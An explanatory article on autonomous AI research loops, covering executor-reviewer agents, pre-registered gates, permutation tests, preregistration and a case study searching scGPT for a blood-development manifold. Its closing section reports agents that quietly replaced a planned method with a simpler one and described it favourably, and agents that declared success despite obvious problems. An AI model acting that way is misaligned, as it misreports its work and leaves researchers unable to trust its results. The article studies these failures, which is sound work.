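# Autonomous AI research loops with executor-reviewer pairs and pre-registered gates: how they work and what they can and cannot establish

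## What an autonomous research loop is

An autonomous research loop is a program in which AI agents repeatedly propose, run and judge experiments without a person approving each step. An agent here is a language model that can edit files, run code, read the output and choose its next action. Most of these loops run experiments entirely on a computer, for example in machine learning or the analysis of existing biological data.

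Many autonomous research loops split the work between two agents. The executor writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The reviewer looks for faults and can reject the work or send it back. A gate is a pass/fail rule, such as a minimum score, that determines whether the loop keeps a result. It is pre-registered if someone wrote it down before examining the relevant data. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, used all of these to search for biological structure inside scGPT, a neural network that models the gene activity of single cells, and then continued by hand with the result that survived.

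The term "research agent" is broader than "autonomous research loop". *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any language-model system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage, so a program that only suggests ideas would qualify. A loop also needs feedback. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) uses the term "closed-loop learning" for a process in which the computer analyses its results and feeds what it has learned into the next cycle.

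### One cycle, step by step

In an invented example, a seed company has a table of 40 bean plants, 20 from a valley farm and 20 from a hill farm, with the yield and 30 leaf measurements for each plant. The company wants to know which leaf traits go with a high yield. It sets the gate in advance, requiring a trait to reach a p-value (explained below) of 0.01 or lower and survive the reviewer's objections.

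The executor starts with the hypothesis that wide-leaved plants yield more. Its experiment is a script that compares the yields of the 20 plants with the widest leaves to those of the other 20. The wide-leaved plants yield 25 grams more on average, with a p-value of 0.002.

The reviewer then judges the result. The p-value clears the gate, but 15 of the 20 wide-leaved plants grew in the valley, where the soil is richer, so the reviewer asks for a comparison of plants within the same farm. The new p-value is 0.4, and the hypothesis fails. The executor records the hypothesis, the script, both p-values and the reason for the rejection in a log. Its next hypothesis is that thick leaves matter, and it uses the log to decide to compare plants within farms from the start. Another test of leaf width, such as dividing width by length, would have belonged to the same branch, which is one hypothesis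 and all the experiments that follow it up.

A student could do this in an afternoon, but the statistics start to matter when the loop does it several hundred times with nobody watching.

### The statistics

*The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, informally defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the observed one. For example, if a coin lands heads in nine of ten tosses, the p-value under the model of a fair coin is about 0.011, because 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences have nine or more heads. The p-value does not give the probability that the coin is fair.

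A permutation test gets a p-value by shuffling labels. Suppose there are eight plants, four wide-leaved and four narrow-leaved, and every wide-leaved plant yields more than every narrow-leaved one. If width has nothing to do with yield, the "wide" labels were equally likely to land on any four of the eight plants. There are 70 ways to choose four plants from eight, and only one gives this result, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. With 40 plants there are too many arrangements to list, so a program shuffles the labels at random instead, perhaps 1,999 times. The real arrangement is counted too, which makes 2,000, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/2,000, or 0.0005, however strong the effect.

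Soil is a confound in the bean example, meaning a factor other than the claimed cause that could produce the same result. Suppose valley plants yield about 100 grams and hill plants about 50, with little variation within each farm. If the program shuffles all 40 labels freely, a gap of 25 grams appears only once or twice in a thousand shuffles, so leaf width looks important. A blocked permutation test shuffles labels only within each farm. Every shuffle then leaves 15 wide labels in the valley and 5 on the hill, which again produces a gap of about 25 grams, so the real gap is not unusual. Blocking works only for factors that somebody thought of and recorded.

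Adam, a robotic yeast laboratory, encountered a confound of this sort when it concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009), in *The Automation of Science*, calculated Adam's p-values by randomly relabelling the replicates, and the p-value for this gene was below 0.0001. But the gene also helps to regulate a protein kinase that affects metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. The low p-value ruled out chance but not this explanation, and Adam's model of yeast did not include kinase control. Sparkes and colleagues list the conclusion as incorrect, though they allow that the gene may have both functions.

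A null model is data altered so that the claimed effect is absent. It is best used to rerun the entire procedure, including any step that selects the strongest result. For example, an executor might correlate each of thirty leaf traits with yield and report the strongest correlation, 0.40 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Shuffling the yields removes any real relation between them and the traits. If the traits are unrelated to one another, rerunning the procedure on the shuffled data will typically give a strongest correlation of about 0.36 in size, and more than a quarter of such runs will give 0.40 or higher, so chance alone could easily explain the reported result.

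This is called the multiple testing problem. At a threshold of 0.05, each worthless trait has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of thirty passes is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The bluntest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold here would be 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, so the leaf-width result at 0.002 would have failed before the reviewer saw it. The correction works only if the count includes every test, even those from abandoned attempts.

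A holdout is data kept out of fitting and used only to test. Suppose a loop fits a formula to 30 of the plants and sets the other 10 aside. With thirty adjustable weights, one for each leaf trait, the formula can match all 30 yields exactly even if leaves have nothing to do with yield. In that case its predictions for the other 10 plants will be useless, which reveals the error. But if the loop tries fifty formulas and keeps whichever does best on those 10 plants, they have become part of the fitting. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard against this in a system that drafts its own tests. Before a search begins, an AI judge verifies that the program scoring candidates during the search and the program scoring the winner afterwards use separate data.

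### Preregistration

Human scientists use preregistration to limit the choices they can make after seeing the data. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) describes it as publicly filing a time-stamped study plan before collecting or accessing the data, usually with an independent registry such as the Open Science Framework. The plan can be a bare design or a full protocol, and readers can later compare it with the published analysis if it is detailed enough. Preregistration mainly guards against HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known"), in which a researcher finds a pattern and then, possibly without noticing, reports it as if it had been predicted.

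Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. According to The Publication Plan's summary, *Likelihood of "negative" publications from large NHLBI clinical trials has increased* (2015), 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published after (8%), and registration was strongly associated with the shift towards null results. The drop is large, but other things about heart trials may also have changed between the two periods, so it can't all be attributed to registration.

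Preregistration is based on the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research. Exploratory work looks for patterns and deliberately keeps the analysis flexible to avoid missing any. Confirmatory work starts from a stated hypothesis, restricts that flexibility, and uses different data from those that suggested the hypothesis. Many papers claim to discover an effect and confirm it in the same experiment, which *Preregistration of exploratory research* calls a logical fallacy. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues also reject rerunning an exploratory study with a new random seed or slightly different settings as a substitute for confirmatory research. They surveyed 115 biostatistics articles and argue that most published studies of statistical methods are exploratory, including some that look confirmatory.

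Autonomous loops fit this scheme poorly, partly because they mostly analyse existing data. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* argues that filing a plan is still worthwhile in that situation because it separates exploration from confirmation. However, the plan's date then proves less, since its author may already have seen the data. A loop also generates hypotheses as it runs, so its builder can fix the gates at the start but not the claims that will later be tested against them. A claim that passes is still exploratory until somebody tests it on new data.

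### Three kinds of loop

How much this matters depends on what the loop is trying to produce.

Some loops optimise a single score. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, an agent edits the training script of a small model, runs it for a few minutes, and keeps the change only if the score on validation data improves. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows the same keep-or-discard rule, but it tests one hypothesis at a time and logs the motivation, the literature, the exact change and the budget before each run. The paper acknowledges that the rule forces greedy hill-climbing. The loop discards any change that worsens the score at first, even one that could have led to a better result later.

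Requiring hypotheses may not improve such a loop's results. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) built a loop whose agent had to write a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, code the idea, test it, and reconcile the outcome with the prediction. It produced an algorithm for finding short recurring patterns in DNA that beat STREME, a standard tool, and ran eleven times faster. Smith then preregistered a test of the loop itself, comparing ten versions of it with blind sampling, which means asking the same model for many fresh answers and keeping the best. Seven of the ten failed to beat blind sampling. The full version scored below it and used seven to eight times as much text. The best results came from a prompt containing only the problem, the interface and the last attempt.

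Smith concludes that this kind of automated research is "sampling, selection, and remixing". This conclusion is persuasive where a benchmark can rank every candidate with little effort, because picking the best of many guesses is then hard to beat. It applies less well to slow laboratory tests, where Smith expects repeated cycles to help more.

Other loops test a set of hypotheses and return a list of claims with verdicts. In *Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (2026), an executor ran the experiments while a second agent, the "brainstormer", reviewed the results, proposed new hypotheses and decided which branches to continue. The pair tested 183 hypotheses over 63 iterations. Two negative results in a row ended a branch, and a positive result had to pass at least one permutation-based null model. The scGPT search is also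 a loop of this kind. Mistakes do more harm in these loops because a wrong hypothesis that passes the gate becomes a false claim, whereas a program that improves on a sound score is better even if the idea behind the change was wrong.

The most ambitious loops aim to produce a finished paper. In *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) leave autoresearch out of their main comparison of such systems because it produces an improved script with measured results rather than a paper. A paper has to hold together as an argument, and in their account the most serious errors occur where its claims go beyond what the system's strongest available check can support. A loop that writes papers can also contain one that improves programs. The Agentic Scientist, for example, first searches for a high-scoring program and then writes a paper about it.

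### From robot scientists to AI scientists

People tried to automate scientific research long before language models. DENDRAL, in the 1960s, worked out chemical structures from mass spectra, and BACON later found equations for scientific laws in data that people supplied. Sparkes and colleagues point out that most such programs neither ran their own experiments nor fed the results back.

Adam did both. It used a logical model of yeast metabolism to find enzymes that yeast appeared to have but that no known yeast gene accounted for. It searched other organisms for genes encoding those enzymes and proposed the most similar yeast genes as candidates. Then it grew yeast strains lacking each candidate gene, with and without selected nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast. King and colleagues report 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve of the hypotheses had no earlier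 evidence and passed at p < 0.05. Manual assays for one enzyme supported all three of Adam's candidate genes. Six other hypotheses were already in the literature but missing from Adam's database. King and colleagues called the new knowledge "modest".

Other systems automated the design of machine-learning models or connected software to laboratory robots. Ding and colleagues observe that in Adam and in automated model design, the goal of the search usually included a way to check the results. Language models let a machine pursue almost any question someone can put into words, and most of these questions have no built-in check.

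The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university collaborators released in 2024, made the idea widely known. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes the system's four phases. First, the system builds up an archive of ideas, scores each from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops those that resemble published work. Second, it runs the experiments and keeps notes in a journal. Third, it writes the paper from the notes and plots. Finally, an automated reviewer, which combines five separate AI reviews into one verdict, scores the manuscript.

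The original version started from human-written code and ran up to five experiments in sequence, with up to four tries at fixing one that crashed. A 2025 version writes its own starting code and explores many variants at once as a tree. It moves through four stages (a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed). After each stage, a language model chooses the most promising variant to continue from. Some branches only repeat an experiment with new random seeds to measure how much the result varies. Other models criticise the code and plots during the run, but the automated reviewer works from the finished PDF. The team submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

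Its successor, The Agentic Scientist, came out in October 2026 and divides the labour more strictly. An ideation agent may read earlier results but may not run experiments. It must commit to a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a list of criteria before a separate execution agent starts work. This resembles preregistration, except that the record is kept in the system's own files. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) presents another system that goes from a stated problem to a finished paper, including a simulated round of peer review and rebuttal.

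Eve, the laboratory robot that followed Adam, now works with language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that Eve has run a closed loop of experiments on yeast. Such loops are still uncommon. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal" in biomedicine. Each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, whereas checking a candidate in mathematics or program search takes almost no time or money.

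## A case: searching a cell model for biological structure

In March 2026, Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen described a search for a map of blood development inside scGPT. AI agents ran the first phase, testing dozens of ideas and rejecting nearly all of them. The paper is a single-author preprint, so what outsiders know about the loop comes from the person who ran it.

### scGPT and the map of blood development

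Nearly all cells in the body carry the same genes but use them to different degrees. For example, a young red blood cell makes large amounts of the protein that carries oxygen, while a mature B cell makes antibodies. Single-cell sequencing measures how much a cell uses each gene, so the record of one cell is a list of thousands of numbers.

scGPT learned from such lists much as a language model learns from text. During training it had to predict the activity of hidden genes from the activity of the others. According to omicverse's *scGPT*, the documentation of a software package that can run the model, the training data covered more than 33 million cells. The model has 12 layers with eight attention heads each, and each head combines information from different genes. The numbers inside these 96 heads carry no labels, so it is hard to tell what the model has learned about biology.

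Blood development, or hematopoiesis, starts with stem cells in the bone marrow. These give rise to early progenitor cells, which produce several lineages, including red blood cells, T cells, B cells, granulocytes (a group of white blood cells) and monocytes, some of which mature into macrophages. Biologists have mapped this lineage tree in detail, so researchers who search for it inside a model can compare what they find with a known answer.

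A manifold is a smooth shape that can have fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, the Earth's surface sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers, latitude and longitude, fix any position on it, and a sailor measures distance along it. The features that Kendiukhov took from scGPT place each cell type in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. If the model holds a manifold of blood development, the blood cells lie near a shape with far fewer dimensions inside that space, and close relatives in the developmental tree are nearer to each other along the shape than distant relatives are. Kendiukhov estimates that this shape has about eight to ten dimensions.

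Researchers at the AI company Goodfire had found a manifold corresponding to the evolutionary tree of life inside Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences. This led Kendiukhov to ask whether a cell model contained a similar structure, and whether that structure could be turned into a small program that works without the rest of the model. Such a program could, for instance, put cells in developmental order, which biologists already do with specialised tools.

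### What the loop varied

The data for the blood search came from Tabula Sapiens, an atlas of human cells. Kendiukhov grouped the immune cells by donor, tissue and cell type and averaged each group into one point, called an anchor. For example, all the monocytes from one donor's spleen would form one anchor. The internal panel, which was used to develop the map, had 298 anchors from five tissues. Averaging reduces noise, but the comparisons are then between labelled groups of cells rather than individual cells.

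Each candidate hypothesis combined a biological target, a set of features taken from scGPT, and a method for fitting a shape to them.

The target was the pattern the loop searched for. Kendiukhov names three kinds: the order of development, the regulation of genes by other genes, and communication between cells. For development, the target was a table of distances, such as the number of developmental steps between two cell types. In a simplified tree, a progenitor leads either to a red-cell precursor or to a monocyte, and the monocyte leads to a macrophage. The monocyte and the macrophage are then one step apart, and the macrophage and the red-cell precursor are three.

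The features could be the model's raw embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent its input), a quantity called attention drift, or a mixture of the two. In the version of drift that Kendiukhov later benchmarked, a program multiplies 1,200 input numbers by weight matrices averaged separately over the early, middle and late layers. It then subtracts the middle result from the early one and the late result from the middle one, which leaves 2,400 numbers. The idea is that changes in a cell's representation from layer to layer may reflect its stage of development.

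The fitting method turned the features into a low-dimensional shape. Isomap links each anchor to its nearest neighbours, measures distances along the links, and arranges the anchors in fewer dimensions to preserve those distances. Geodesic MDS also works from distances along such paths. Neither method needs the developmental tree to produce its shape.

Latent Embedding Transfer (LET), the third method, does use the tree. It learns a linear map that gives each anchor a short list of numbers, for example ten. The predicted distance between two anchors is the angle between their lists multiplied by a constant. Training then minimises this quantity:

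(predicted distances − target distances)² + α × (original features − reconstructed features)²

The first term pulls the map towards the known tree. The second keeps the map from losing too much of the original information, and α sets the balance between the two.

With drift features and ten dimensions, the map has 24,000 weights and only 298 anchors to learn from, so it could fit the training anchors well even if scGPT had learned nothing about development. The evidence has to come from anchors left out of training. Success on those anchors shows that a simple map can recover the tree from scGPT's features, which is a weaker claim than that the features already have the shape of the tree.

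Three targets, three kinds of features and three fitting methods make 27 combinations, and the choice of attention heads and other settings multiplies that number. A person could try a few of these in a week, but a loop can work through them one after another.

### How the loop tested and dropped a branch

Kendiukhov says little about how the executor worked in this search, but *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes a similar loop more fully. In that study, which tested 141 hypotheses about two cell models, the executor received a hypothesis specification, wrote and ran a Python experiment, and reported effect sizes, p-values and pass/fail verdicts. The executor in the scGPT search probably did much the same.

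The scGPT loop also checked its files before it interpreted a result. It confirmed that the files were in the right places, rebuilt missing ones, downloaded any it could not rebuild, and checked the accompanying descriptions of the data. In the last cycle for the blood-development hypothesis, both checks passed and no files had to be rebuilt or downloaded. These checks can stop an agent from analysing a missing or mislabelled file, but they can't detect a badly designed analysis.

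The adversarial reviewer rejected any candidate that failed a gate or showed "confound sensitivity". An example of the latter would be an apparent developmental pattern that really came from differences between donors. The gates only require comparing numbers with thresholds, but Kendiukhov gives no threshold for when a confound undermines a result, which takes judgement to decide.

Rejected branches had effects that were too small or did not hold up on data left out of the fit. The paper's supplement mentions "fast pivot rules" for moving on to another idea but does not state them, so readers can't tell how many attempts each branch received, whether it succeeded or not.

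### The gates

A candidate had to pass five numerical gates.

The first gate required a trustworthiness of at least 0.80. Kendiukhov describes trustworthiness as the fraction of each point's nearest neighbours in the original features that are still its neighbours in the simplified shape. An anchor that kept eight of its ten nearest neighbours would score 0.8. This gate tests only whether the simplified shape is faithful to the features and does not involve biology.

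The next three gates required a correlation of at least 0.20 between predicted and target distances on held-out anchors. The correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if the pairs of anchors come in the same order by predicted distance as by developmental distance. The loop had to reach 0.20 with three kinds of holdout:

- In the random holdout, the test anchors were a random selection.
- In the donor holdout, they came from people whose cells played no part in the fit. A map that had learned the peculiarities of particular donors would do badly here.
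- In the clade holdout, they belonged to a whole lineage left out of the fit. The map might have to place B cells, for example, without having trained on any.

The last gate was a p-value of at most 0.001 in a permutation test blocked by donor and tissue.

Kendiukhov calls the gates pre-registered and states in the supplement that the thresholds were set before any panel was evaluated, but the list of thresholds there omits the permutation test. The paper mentions no public registry or dated plan, so readers can't verify the timing from the paper.

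### H65 passes and H66 fails

After the reviewer had rejected dozens of branches, hypothesis 65 (H65), which concerned blood development, became the first to pass every gate. The table below gives its scores on the internal panel of 298 anchors, with a ten-dimensional LET map.

| Gate | Required | H65, internal panel |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | at least 0.80 | 0.979 |
| Correlation, random holdout | at least 0.20 | 0.495 |
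| Correlation, donor holdout | at least 0.20 | 0.496 |
| Correlation, clade holdout | at least 0.20 | 0.382 |
| Blocked-permutation p | at most 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The map did about as well on new donors as on random anchors, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on a few individuals. It did worse on new lineages. A correlation of 0.382 is well above the gate but still leaves many pairs of anchors in the wrong order.

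The paper pairs H65 with H66, another branch that used the same pipeline with a different biological target. H66 failed, and Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that the pipeline does not produce a positive result for every target. The paper does not give H66's target, its scores or the gates it missed.

Two of H65's figures, the trustworthiness of 0.979 and the p-value of 0.0005, are uncertain. The paper's results table gives a trustworthiness of 0.979 for the internal panel, but the running text gives 0.993, along with the p-value. Both 0.993 and 0.0005 also appear in a table for a separate panel of 165 anchors from seven donors, which Kendiukhov later used to test the finished map on new data. Kendiukhov may have reported them for the internal panel by mistake.

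A more innocent explanation is that the text's three numbers for the internal panel may describe an earlier fit of the same anchors by a method other than LET. That would explain why the third number, a correlation of 0.835 between distances along the manifold and biological distances, appears in neither table. The supplement gives this explanation some support, because it lists a replication with LET among the tests that came after H65 emerged. If so, the correlations in the table above would also date from after the first success, and the paper would not contain the holdout scores on which the reviewer originally accepted H65.

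Either value passes the trustworthiness gate, because 0.979 and 0.993 are both far above 0.80. The p-value for H65 on the internal panel is less certain, because it appears only in the running text.

Kendiukhov also examined whether the map puts cells in the right order along individual lineages. It does this much better for some lineages than for others. In the supplement's expanded panel, the rank correlation with developmental order was 0.77 for red blood cells, 0.57 for granulocytes and 0.61 for the path from stem cells to early progenitors, all with p-values below 0.02. From monocytes to macrophages it was only 0.08, with a p-value of 0.24.

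### What the paper documents about the loop

The paper explains what the loop searched for and what it had to achieve, but gives few details of how the search unfolded. It does not name the language model behind the executor or the reviewer, so readers can't tell whether the same model played both roles. It also omits their instructions and the exact number of rejected branches. Readers can't infer from the label H65 that 64 hypotheses came before it, because the paper does not explain the numbering. One branch can also contain many experiments.

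The paper is also unclear about exactly where the automated phase ended. The main text assigns the follow-up tests of H65 to a manual phase led by the author, but the supplement lists several of the same tests as a stage of the autonomous loop.

The 141-hypothesis screen is much better documented. Kendiukhov names the model behind that loop, OpenAI's Codex 5.3, and reports 52 productive iterations and one that failed to start. About 70 of the hypotheses were clearly negative, 30 were inconclusive and 40 were positive at least in direction. The paper also links to a public repository for the experiment scripts, the report from each iteration, the raw results and the code that ran the loop.

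For the full logs of the scGPT search, the main text refers readers to the supplement, which refers them to an "iterations" folder in the project repository, but Kendiukhov gives no address for it. Those logs should show how close the rejected branches came to passing, how badly H66 failed, and whether the reviewer ever rejected a candidate that had cleared all the numerical gates.

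## What the executor does

Kendiukhov's paper gives few details about the executor, but builders of other loops have described their executors step by step. In the simplest loops, one agent does everything, including choosing the next experiment and judging the last one. In larger loops, separate agents do some of these jobs.

### The simplest rule

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, reduces the loop to three files. The first prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the code that builds and trains a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains instructions in ordinary English, which a person writes. The user points a coding agent such as Claude or Codex to the instructions and leaves it to work overnight. In pseudocode, the loop is:

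```
best_code  = the original training code
best_score = score after training with best_code for 5 minutes

repeat until a person stops the loop:
    new_code  = best_code with a change chosen by the agent
    new_score = score after training with new_code for 5 minutes
    write the change and new_score in the log
    if new_score < best_score:          (lower is better)
        best_code  = new_code
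        best_score = new_score
```

The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it did not train on. A model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. The five-minute limit allows about twelve experiments an hour and makes their scores comparable, whatever the agent changed. However, it favours models that learn quickly on the machine used, and Karpathy warns that scores from different machines are not comparable.

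Fortune (2026) reported in March that Karpathy had let an agent run for two days, in which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training time. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. That speedup is better evidence than the scores from the search, because changes that helped the small model only by luck would be unlikely to help the larger one.

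The rule keeps any improvement, however small, so it can keep a program that scored higher only by luck. The agent also sees scores on the same validation text hundreds of times, so that text is no longer a true holdout. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), people who scaled up the loop called this its central weakness.

### One turn in detail

The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* spent about ten weeks designing an image classifier. It received a brief with the research question and limits on the design, a description of the steps to follow, and later a rule that every idea must cite an earlier result or state that it is the agent's own extrapolation. Each turn went as follows:

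1. The agent reads the log of earlier experiments and, once it has access, searches the literature.
2. It chooses one thing to change and explains why the change might help.
3. It edits the code or settings and checks that the new model is within the limits on size and computation.
4. It records the reason, the exact change and the budget in the log.
5. It submits the training job and stops. A small program wakes it when the job ends.
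6. It reads the score, adds the result and a short interpretation to the log, and keeps or reverts the change.

The fourth step comes before the result, so as long as nobody edits the entry, the agent can't quietly change an experiment's purpose after seeing the result. But the log does not require a numerical prediction, so the agent has a lot of freedom in interpreting the result.

Some turns require more investigation. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for research on the later stages of language-model training, an agent had set up a program to watch its training log. Twelve hours into the run, the program woke the agent with new test results. The agent compared the model's answers before training and after 25 steps, looking for any that had got stuck repeating the same text. It detected these by compressing the end of each answer, because repetitive text shrinks much more than ordinary text.

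The model repeated itself when it always chose the most likely next word, as it did in most of the test tasks. Training had used answers generated with some randomness and had not reduced the repetition. The agent read the training software, replaced the part that generates answers so that some were produced without randomness, and trained with the new version. In the same turn, it removed the larger logic puzzles from the training data. Because it made both changes at once, any improvement in the next run could have come from either one.

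### The log as memory

A language model does not remember earlier sessions, so a long search depends on what the agent writes down. Each iteration of the Claude Opus 5 loop in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) starts from the last saved version of the code and notes, and the agent loses anything it did not save before the time limit.

The log can be as simple as a spreadsheet file. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), it lists each model's name, basic idea and scores. The file starts with the scores of standard models, so the agent has a baseline to beat. The instructions forbid the agent to stop and ask whether to continue, and if it stops anyway, a program prompts it to continue. Runs typically lasted 50 to 200 iterations.

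The log in the architecture study eventually became too long for the agent to use effectively, so the team had the agent write a summary of what it had learned and read that along with the log. The team also tried dropping the fixed format for log entries to save text, but reports that the agent's decisions got worse.

### Proposing agents and parallel workers

In plain autoresearch, the agent runs whatever it thinks of next. *Rehearse* (2026) adds a judge, which ranks several proposed changes before any run and sends only the top-ranked one to training. The judge can look up the outcomes of similar past experiments. Ranking proposals first saves computing time if the judge ranks well, but the loop never tests the rejected proposals, so it can't show whether they would have worked.

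Other systems divide the search among several agents. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), agents with different specialities share the history of earlier attempts, including crashes, while a separate evaluator determines the scores. The loop improved all three of its starting recipes without human intervention during the search.

Parallel workers try more ideas, but they can repeat one another's mistakes unless they share what they learn. The architecture study ran one experiment at a time so that the effect of each change would be clear.

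### Drift towards small refinements

The 2026 architecture study, which used a single leading language model, shows how a keep-or-discard loop can stop producing useful changes. The agent's first change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, from about 70% to 91%, which was roughly 80% of its total improvement on that dataset.

Progress nearly stopped after 13 experiments. The agent kept only six of its next 29 changes, and those six added an average of 0.17 percentage points each. One added 0.01 points, or one image in CIFAR-10's standard 10,000-image test set. The agent later discarded another change with the same gain. The team did not repeat every accepted experiment with new random seeds, so some of the smallest improvements may be noise.

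A later phase used ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The agent found a component that improved accuracy by 0.26 points and then tried five narrow variations of it, all of which failed. During these attempts, it repeatedly called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next experiment was another variation.

The study attributes most of this behaviour to the keep-or-discard rule, under which the agent always builds on the current best design. Its main evidence is that the agent behaved differently when people changed its working conditions. The share of experiments that changed the code rather than the settings rose from 5% to 76% after the agent gained the ability to search the literature. But the team had also rewritten the brief to permit code changes, so literature access may have contributed little to the increase. The rule also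 does not explain why, after a bold idea failed, the agent made cautious proposals for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt.

This was one run of one agent, but other teams describe similar problems. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) calls the narrowing of an agent's edits "algorithmic mode collapse". In its examples from plain autoresearch, the agent tries many kinds of change during roughly the first 60 iterations, including to the model's structure, the data and the training method. *Rehearse* describes a "confidence cliff", in which a loop that has accumulated successes becomes more committed to what it chooses to try next while those choices become less reliable.

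### Experiment cards and a store of judgement

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. Their loop trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk through a field of obstacles. An earlier version of the loop, modelled on autoresearch, had drifted towards refining its best configuration. The score was a weighted average of the robot's success rates at six obstacle densities, with extra weight on fields more crowded than the one it trained in.

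The new loop had eleven parallel streams. Five each worked on one family of methods, and the other six combined those methods, tuned them or looked for new ones. A continuously running Claude session coordinated specialised agents that searched the literature, proposed experiments, wrote code, checked it, fixed crashes and analysed results. Before training for each experiment, an agent filled in a fixed-format card with the reason for the experiment, the expected result, and the outcome that would prove the prediction wrong. These entries could not be changed once the experiment ran. Other agents later added the score, an analysis that separated findings from interpretation, and the next open question.

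For example, one card required an improvement of at least 3 points. The robot improved by 2.6, and the loop recorded the hypothesis as falsified. Under Karpathy's rule, the same result would have counted as a success. The team later published the project's files, including the cards, so outsiders can check what the cards contain more easily than they can check when the agents wrote them.

The loop also added kkanbu, a store of one researcher's judgement about what makes research worthwhile. It contained 54 statements with reasons and confidence levels, joined by 79 links. One statement was "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me". The researcher stated twelve directly, and the rest came from interviews in which a language model asked the questions and the researcher approved the answers.

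Agents consulted kkanbu when choosing what to search for, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results and which question to pursue next. A program retrieved the relevant statements, and a language model used them to write an answer in the researcher's voice. Kkanbu alone was supposed to make subjective judgements, although only the agents' instructions enforced this.

The team ran the loop with and without kkanbu in 2026:

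| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Hypotheses falsified, among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from training | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Best score from a filter added after training | 92.43 | none tried |

The best-trained robot came from the version without the store, after two failed experiments. An agent analysed the failures and found that the program demonstrating how to walk through the obstacles never stepped sideways, so a robot that imitated it could not learn to sidestep. The next experiment added sidestepping and braking to the demonstrations, and the score reached about 12 points above the stream's starting point.

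The loop explored a wider range of ideas with kkanbu. Only the loop with kkanbu tried changing the robot's behaviour after training, using a filter that adjusts its speed and direction near obstacles. The filter raised one robot's score by 4.89 points, though this is probably a slight overestimate because the team chose the best of five filter settings using the same test that produced the score. Kkanbu also helped streams share lessons. Without it, about seven streams separately discovered the problem with the demonstrations before one fixed it.

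These differences may not be due to kkanbu, because a different researcher operated each version. The team originally planned to give the second version fixed extracts from the same store, which would have separated the value of the researcher's opinions from the value of looking them up for each decision. They never built that version.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the cards and the division of roles are enough to prevent drift, since neither version drifted. This is plausible, but both versions had cards, so the only comparison without cards is with the team's earlier loop. Both versions were also told to seek understanding rather than a higher score, which could also have prevented drift.

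### Changing the experiment and declaring success

A card records what the executor agreed to test, but the executor may then build something else. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with little human help, three of which failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code.

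One of the failed projects was meant to combine two published methods so that a model could learn to plan ahead in a simulated world. Training was slow, and the executor ran into time limits after completing 1% of the steps. It then replaced the planning method with a simpler standard one, which it described as more efficient and in line with current research. Even if the new program ran, it could no longer test the original idea. In another project, after an error in reproducing an existing method, the executor made a series of simplifications instead of fixing the error.

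Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift". They also list "overexcitement" among the recurring failures, where agents declared success despite obvious problems. Their system had an agent for deciding what to do after a failed experiment, but people ended most of the failed experiments. The fourth project became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors. Before that, people and Claude edited the paper together in two rounds, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims.

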